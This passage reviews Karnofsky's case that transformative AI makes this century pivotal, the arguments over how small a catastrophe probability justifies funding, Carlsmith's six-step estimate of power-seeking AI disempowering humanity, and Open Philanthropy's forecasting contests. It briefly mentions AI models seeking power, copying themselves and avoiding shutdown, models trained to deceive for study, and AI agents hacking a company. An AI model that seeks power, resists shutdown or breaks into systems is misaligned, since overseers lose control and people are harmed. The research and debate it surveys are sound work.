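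AI could restore the loop, because it is easier to build more computers than to raise more scientists. Karnofsky called a system that could do this PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It would only need to match human scientists, because its owners could make as many copies as their computers could run. He warned that things could go wrong very quickly if such systems pursued goals incompatible with human ones.

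The journalist Ezra Klein objected that progress is often limited by something other than ideas, since new drugs still need human trials and houses still need wood. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Karnofsky replied that researchers could at least test many more drugs at once, and that AI systems need little besides metal, electricity and cooling. He added that if nobody could turn the new wealth into things people need, that would be very bad news, and the change would still be enormous. He makes a better case for the size of the change than for its speed, because research can go only as fast as its slowest essential step.

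To estimate the timing, Karnofsky relied heavily on comparing AI models with the brain, a method he had given little weight in 2016. No AI model had yet been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by computations performed. By 2100, developers would be able to afford to train brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks, and perhaps to run as many computations as all animal brains had performed during evolution. This method and a survey of AI researchers both suggested that something like PASTA was more likely than not this century. Karnofsky conceded that AI forecasting was not an established field and had no expert consensus comparable to the one on climate change.

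He devoted much of the series to answering the feeling that all this is too wild to be true. He argued that the present is already strange, because the economy cannot keep growing at its current rate for much more than another 8,200 years without running out of atoms in the galaxy. Even someone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy in 100,000 years must accept that people alive today are among the first who will ever live. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that nothing extraordinary happens in their own lifetime. But it gives little reason to expect transformative AI in this century rather than one of the next 80, so the case for that timing still depends on the forecasts.

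### The dated forecasts after 2025 and 2026

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of the series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had given the same 10% minimum in 2016 for the 20 years to 2036, and five of those years had now passed. Spread evenly, 10% is 0.5% a year over 20 years and 0.67% a year over 15, so he had become slightly more confident that the technology would come soon.

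These forecasts now look too cautious. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, which is much of what PASTA would do. The economy has not yet changed on the scale of the industrial revolution, so transformative AI has not arrived by Karnofsky's definition. "More than 10%" by 2036 is still correct as a minimum, but it no longer helps anyone plan. 2060 also looks very late as the date for even odds.

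### How small a probability is enough

Karnofsky's summary doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. He wrote that his thesis was "likely enough that the world urgently needs more attention on it", and he told Klein it was a serious possibility, not something he knew. He did not argue that a tiny chance would be enough. In the interview about the series, he mentioned the view that much of the same work might follow from a 0.1% chance of living in the most important century, and added, "I'm not really sure it does".

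Other researchers came closer to saying that a modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify action. Paul Christiano, whom Karnofsky credits as a major influence on his thinking, estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. According to *Why AI risk might be solved*, concerted effort on this neglected problem could halve that loss. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave a lower estimate of 0.4% for the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that he still believed major efforts to reduce it were justified. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* saw similar reasoning in Karnofsky's 2016 minimum, which was "sufficient for the set of actions we're currently trying to justify".

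The general argument has four premises:

1. AI has at least a modest probability *p* of causing a global catastrophe.
2. The harm *L* from that catastrophe would be enormous.
3. An available action would remove a share *r* of the danger at a cost *c*, and *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*.
4. The same resources would not do more good elsewhere, and the action does not create other dangers that cancel the benefit.

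If all four premises are true, it makes sense to act now without waiting for a better estimate. Under the third premise, the action is worth its cost whenever *p* is above *c*/(*rL*). If that threshold is 0.1%, someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both act, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) is the clearest academic statement of this reasoning. In it, Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday". His rule is that the greater the possible harm, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that, for AI,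 the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside.

Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather caused its booster seals to fail, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours against launching, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. For a technology that might threaten eight billion people, he suggests using commercial aviation's safety record, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

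A bar that low is a good reason for a journal not to dismiss the subject, but it is less useful to a funder, because many dangers exceed it and must compete for the same money. The bar would be far lower if it fell in strict proportion to the harm. NASA's target allowed an average of 0.00007 deaths per launch. With eight billion lives at stake, the same average would require a risk below about one in 114 trillion, which nobody can distinguish from zero.

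### Pascal's mugging

Acting on risks that small can be criticized as Pascal's mugging, a criticism Karnofsky had answered in 2016. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save an astronomical number of lives. However unlikely you think he is to be telling the truth, he can name a number large enough that paying him has the higher expected value. People cannot judge such tiny probabilities, so the size of the promise ends up determining the decision. There may also be an equally tiny chance that paying him causes a disaster.

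Probabilities of 1% or 10% do not have this problem. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that about 1% of people have red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. AI safety workers gave the post's author estimates of 10%, 20%, 50% and even 99% for the chance of human extinction within ten years. The author's own guess was about 1%, which they still thought was high enough to justify strict regulation.

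The probability that matters most is the chance that one's actions will prevent a catastrophe, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. Handing it over would be foolish even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that it would make any difference is tiny. Thornley thinks that work on AI safety has a large enough chance of making a difference, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone with real influence over AI. Karnofsky's 2016 reply to the mugging charge does not address this point, because it concerned the chance that transformative AI would arrive.

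A large funder can pass Thornley's test more easily than a small donor. If a $1 billion programme removes one hundredth of a 1% risk of catastrophe, it has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing one, which is small but within the range that people insure against. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1,000 donation has a one in 10 billion chance.

### Why the budget still depends on the estimate

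Even when a modest probability justifies acting, the right amount to spend can depend heavily on the estimate. This reference's own calculation assumes that the benefit of AI grants is proportional to the catastrophe probability *p* and, following Karnofsky's guess, that ten times the money does twice the good. A budget *B* then does good in proportion to *pB*^0.301. The calculation also assumes that the funder keeps giving until its last dollar does as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, and that the good done by a dollar elsewhere stays fixed.

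The value of the last dollar is proportional to *pB*^−0.699, so the best budget is proportional to *p*^(1/0.699), or *p*^1.43. Put more simply, when the budget is ten times as large, the last dollar does a fifth as much good. A risk five times as high therefore justifies ten times the money. If $10 million is the right budget at 1%, the others follow:

| Catastrophe probability | Best budget |
|---|---|
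| 0.4% | $2.7 million |
| 1% | $10 million |
| 5% | $100 million |
| 10% | $270 million |
| 20% | $727 million |

Every estimate in the table justifies some spending, but the best budget at 20% risk is about 73 times the best budget at 1%. Compared with the best budget, a funder that spends $727 million when the risk is 1% loses the equivalent of $630 million in grants at its usual bar. A funder that spends $10 million when the risk is 20% loses about $1 billion, although it still achieves more than a quarter of what the larger budget would. A funder that thinks the two risks equally likely should spend about $289 million, and learning which is correct would be worth about $184 million to it.

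The ratio depends on the assumptions. It falls from 73 to 20 if returns diminish faster, so that each tenfold increase in money adds the same amount of good. The benefit also may not be proportional to the risk, since the risk might be high because the problem is hard to solve. The bar can stay fixed only if the funder has enough money to expand its AI work without giving up better grants elsewhere.

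### Objections to the argument

Critics of the series complain that its main claim is too vague to test. Karnofsky gave no measure for comparing the importance of two centuries, and "could be" might mean almost any probability. At one point he estimated a 15–30% probability that the label "most important century" fits in some sense, but he also wrote that the general idea would be right even if the label proved wrong. Readers may therefore agree with a weak version of the thesis and believe they have accepted a strong one.

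Karnofsky's defenders can reply that a funder can make grants without ranking centuries by importance. The funder needs to know when AI might automate research, how likely that is to end in disaster, and what money can do about it. The series gives dated forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive, which people can check. The complaint is more serious for catastrophe, because Karnofsky gave no probability that readers could test.

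It is also unclear what people who accept the argument should do. Karnofsky admitted this and wrote that many actions might make things either better or worse, so he ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. He asked readers to take any robustly good actions they could find and otherwise prepare to help later, for example by learning about AI, moving towards a relevant career or meeting others who care about the problem. He also asked them to fill in a form so that he could find people with particular skills. This was sensible advice for individuals, but it gave a large funder little guidance on what to support.

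That gap has since narrowed. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2025 by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted to see. One is to train models to deceive and study how to detect the deception. Researchers can tell whether much of this work has succeeded, so the third premise depends less on guesswork than it did in 2021.

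The losses from a false alarm depend on the action taken. If the danger proves imaginary, safety researchers will have lost some years they could have spent on other work. A worldwide pause in AI development would delay new medicines and economic growth for everyone, and the people who had called for it would lose credibility. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that governments would have acted far too late on climate change if they had waited for certainty. This is a good answer to people who demand proof, but it doesn't justify every precaution at a 1% risk. If two actions would remove the same share of the danger but one entails 100 times the losses, the danger must be 100 times as probable to justify that one.

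### Karnofsky's views since joining Anthropic

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company and others have reason to be wary of his judgments about it. In the July interview, he rated humanity's handling of advanced AI at close to 0 out of 10, but he expected "a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". He considered these views consistent because a disaster can be unlikely and still far more likely than anyone should accept.

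Recent progress gave Karnofsky some hope. For about two and a half years, researchers had been able to study systems capable enough to show early versions of the dangers but not to take over the world. Companies also trained these systems largely on short, well-defined tasks, which he thought was unlikely to teach them to seek power. An earlier arrival of transformative AI could therefore make catastrophe less likely if AI reached human level before developers switched to longer and more open-ended tasks. Karnofsky was not confident of this.

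He had argued in an earlier post, *Success without dignity*, that effort is most valuable when events could still go many different ways. In a logistic (S-shaped) model of this idea, a little more effort changes the chance of disaster, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so it has about 16 times as much effect at 20% as at 1%. Under this rule, the ratio between the two budgets in the earlier example falls from 73 to about 54, which is still very large.

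Karnofsky's doubts about whether AI work does any good are a greater problem for the argument from modest probabilities. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a given action turning out well was "50+ε%", or barely above half. Alignment research might create a false sense of security or help a would-be dictator control powerful systems. If a project's possible benefit and harm are equally large, a 60% chance of helping gives it 20% of the expected benefit of a sure success, and a 51% chance gives it only 2%. A risk threshold of 0.1% for a sure success then rises to 0.5% in the first case and 5% in the second. At 5%, the person who believes the risk is 1% should no longer act, but the one who believes it is 20% still should.

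Karnofsky agreed that doubling all the work on AI safety would have a better than 51% chance of helping, because some of the errors would cancel out. This makes a good overall result more likely, but it doesn't increase the average benefit of each project, so the threshold doesn't change. He still thought AI was probably the most important cause to work on, though not by orders of magnitude. He added that GiveWell's success had also benefited AI safety, although people had once told him that working on GiveWell made no sense.

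At Anthropic he also argued for relaxing a policy that had put the burden of proof on the developer, as Price recommends. Earlier versions implied that the company would stop developing its models if it could not keep the risks low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, instead relies on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, points out that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

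Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped alone would mostly help less careful rivals. He also thought that being unable to show that a risk is low is far from being able to convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

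## Paying forecasters and critics to test the risk estimates, 2021 to 2026

Karnofsky's 2016 essays and his "Most Important Century" series gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave one in April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He presented it as his own rough view, not the organisation's. Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to criticise the report, and later paid essayists and forecasters to challenge its thinking about AI more generally.

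### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. He divided the path to that outcome into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
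2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation (95%).

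Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the six probabilities.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. Multiplying the steps together gave about 1% with optimistic values for every step and about 40% with pessimistic ones. A long chain of steps can also bias the answer downwards. Someone who gives every step 80% because they hesitate to go higher will end up at 26% after six steps but 51% after three. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then. He regarded the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

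Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. Four of them show where the disagreements lay:

| | Such systems by 2070 | Safe systems much harder to build | Disempowerment, after $1 trillion of damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
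| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Wallace, a philosopher, mainly doubted that the systems would exist in time. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that do not seek power. Thorstad, also a philosopher, thought the systems would probably arrive but saw very little reason to expect them to be dangerous. He still thinks the argument has a gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that it needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

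Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem.

The median of the twelve estimates is about 3%, but the mean is about 17% because three reviewers gave 30% or more. An expected-value calculation that gives every reviewer equal weight uses the mean. A funder that wants to limit the influence of extreme answers would prefer the median and would spend far less.

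### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change Open Philanthropy's views on two probabilities. The first was the chance that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. The second was the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if AGI arrives by 2070. The contest defined AGI as roughly AI that can cheaply learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at human cost or less.

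The judges came from both the global health and the long-termist sides of the organisation. Open Philanthropy reported that their beliefs ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. In the earlier budget example, a tenfold difference in risk justified about 27 times the spending, so the judges disagreed by enough to support very different AI programmes.

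The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. Most of the winners argued for lower risk or later AI. Quintin Pope, for example, argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun safety measures, and David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%.

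Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared the first prize with Pope for *AGI and the EMH*, which looks for evidence in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up the interest rate that borrowers must offer. In a standard economic model, the rate after inflation is roughly

*r = ρ + γg + δ*

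where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. Long-term rates were low, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

This is good evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about modest risks of catastrophe. A 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 1% chance adds about 0.03. Rates often move by more than that for ordinary reasons. Investors could also be wrong, and they have little incentive to bet on extinction because they would have little time to spend any winnings.

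Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Some readers thought that prizes for reassuring essays sent the wrong message at an urgent time. Others wanted to know how the entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views.

### Forecasting grants and the 2022 tournament

Most of the money for testing estimates went to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock is known for his work on superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of accurate predictions, usually about the near future. The support, including a planning grant to his university, came to about $16.9 million:

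- October 2021: Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records $275,000 for Tetlock's team to plan a possible large tournament on distant and hard-to-define events.
- December 2022: Open Philanthropy gave FRI $6.3 million over three years to improve forecasting as a tool for public policy and for reducing existential risk.
- 2023: Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk from AI.
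- September 2023: Open Philanthropy awarded a $75,000 prize for FRI's report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).
- February 2025: Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.08 million over three years for research on forecasting methods, estimates of existential risk and early warning signs.

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 without funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave the prize afterwards, outside the essay contest, and Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

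The tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with FRI, describes four stages in which participants worked with teams of other forecasters to revise their forecasts and written reasons. They could win prizes for reasoning that helped others predict more accurately.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it scored forecasts beyond 2030 by asking participants for their own estimates and for predictions of what the other experts and superforecasters would say, then giving the highest scores to those who predicted their peers best. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who predict their peers well also predict events well, but superforecasters did better only because they were better at guessing what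 other superforecasters thought. They form a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

These forecasts are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Humanity could lose all power over its future without anyone dying, which would count in his estimate but not in the XPT's. Some of the sceptics' main arguments were specifically about killing people. They pointed out that millions live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

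The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their views after months of argument, despite incentives to persuade one another.

The two groups agreed much more about money. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups on average gave AI the largest share. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the time. A funder could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimates and still give the next grant to AI safety. But the choice of estimate greatly affects the size of the whole programme, because by the earlier budget calculation a 3% risk justifies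 about 19 times as much spending as a 0.38% risk.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The $150,000 grant paid for an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which FRI asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts. FRI found them through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, so the funder helped choose one side of the debate.

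According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said something other than the arguments had moved them. The groups had engaged with each other's arguments, since each could summarise the other's case well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

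Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would stay difficult. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and it put more trust in arguments with many steps. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

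The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. A long-termist, who cares about a disaster in 2500 as much as one in 2050, would find the sceptics' thousand-year estimate less reassuring than their estimate for 2100. But it does not show that money spent now would prevent a disaster centuries away.

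FRI also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

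An invented example shows why strong evidence can do so little to narrow the disagreement. A concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 20% thinks the tests will probably find such abilities, and would move to 21% if they did and 18.5% if they did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% thinks the tests probably will not find them, and would move to 0.3% if they did and 0.1% if they did not. The gap between the two estimates would grow from 19.9 to 20.7 percentage points if the tests found the abilities, and shrink to 18.4 if they did not.

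The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face is the kind of evidence they had in mind, although breaking into a company falls far short of disempowering humanity.

### How the forecasts have scored

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Over all 38 questions,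 which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some later forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the best result was 40.7%, but forecasters missed by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, they predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among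 the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

Forecasters who were wrong about AI progress may still be right about catastrophe, because faster progress mainly affects the first of Carlsmith's steps, whether the systems arrive in time. If that step becomes certain and the others stay the same, Carlsmith's original estimate rises from 5% to 8%, Garfinkel's from 0.4% to about 1.4%, and Wallace's from 2% to about 17%. Thorstad's barely changes, because his doubts are about what happens after the systems arrive. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected powerful AI this century but still put the risk at 0.12%. In the XPT data, the institute's researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy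 on the early questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

Superforecasters' errors about AI progress still matter for estimates of the risk. In a survey after the XPT, they raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Early arrival would also leave less time to make AI safe, which could raise the probabilities of the later steps in Carlsmith's argument. And if superforecasters failed to predict the progress because they assume that the world changes slowly, the same assumption supports their low estimates of catastrophe.

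The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked its panel about this link directly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

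Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. But when asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates look late, given that AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

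Predicting what a panel will believe is different from predicting the event itself. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in its account of an earlier question and corrected it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

### Effects on the funder's spending

There is little evidence that any of this work changed what the funder spends on AI. When announcing the prizes, Schukraft did not name any estimate or grant that the essays or the XPT had changed. Spending then rose steeply and was expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, although most of the prizewinners had argued that the danger was smaller or further off. This does not prove that the funder ignored their arguments, because better models had created more useful safety research to pay for, and the superforecasters also favoured extra money for AI.

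Forecasting records helped persuade Berger that powerful AI might arrive soon, but they gave him no comparable reason to prefer one catastrophe estimate over another.

Open Philanthropy meanwhile made forecasting a separate cause, with two full-time staff from January 2024. In *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) hoped to improve high-stakes decisions but was not yet sure which projects would do so. Several commenters questioned whether forecasting deserved philanthropic money, and he added a note pointing readers to a reply.

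The critics have a reasonable case on the AI grants. FRI has carefully measured the disagreement about catastrophe but has done little to resolve it. Outsiders also cannot tell which forecast would change the funding, because the grants lack thresholds, as Karnofsky's 2018 deal did.

Still, the research is cheap compared with the decisions it might improve. In the earlier budget example, learning whether the risk was 1% or 20% was worth about $184 million to the funder, roughly 11 times what it has given to Tetlock's team and FRI. Even a partial answer could repay the cost if it came in time to affect the budget. But most of the questions in the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters will be answered in 2030, and by then the funder will have committed at least another $3 billion to AI if it keeps to its 2026 pace.
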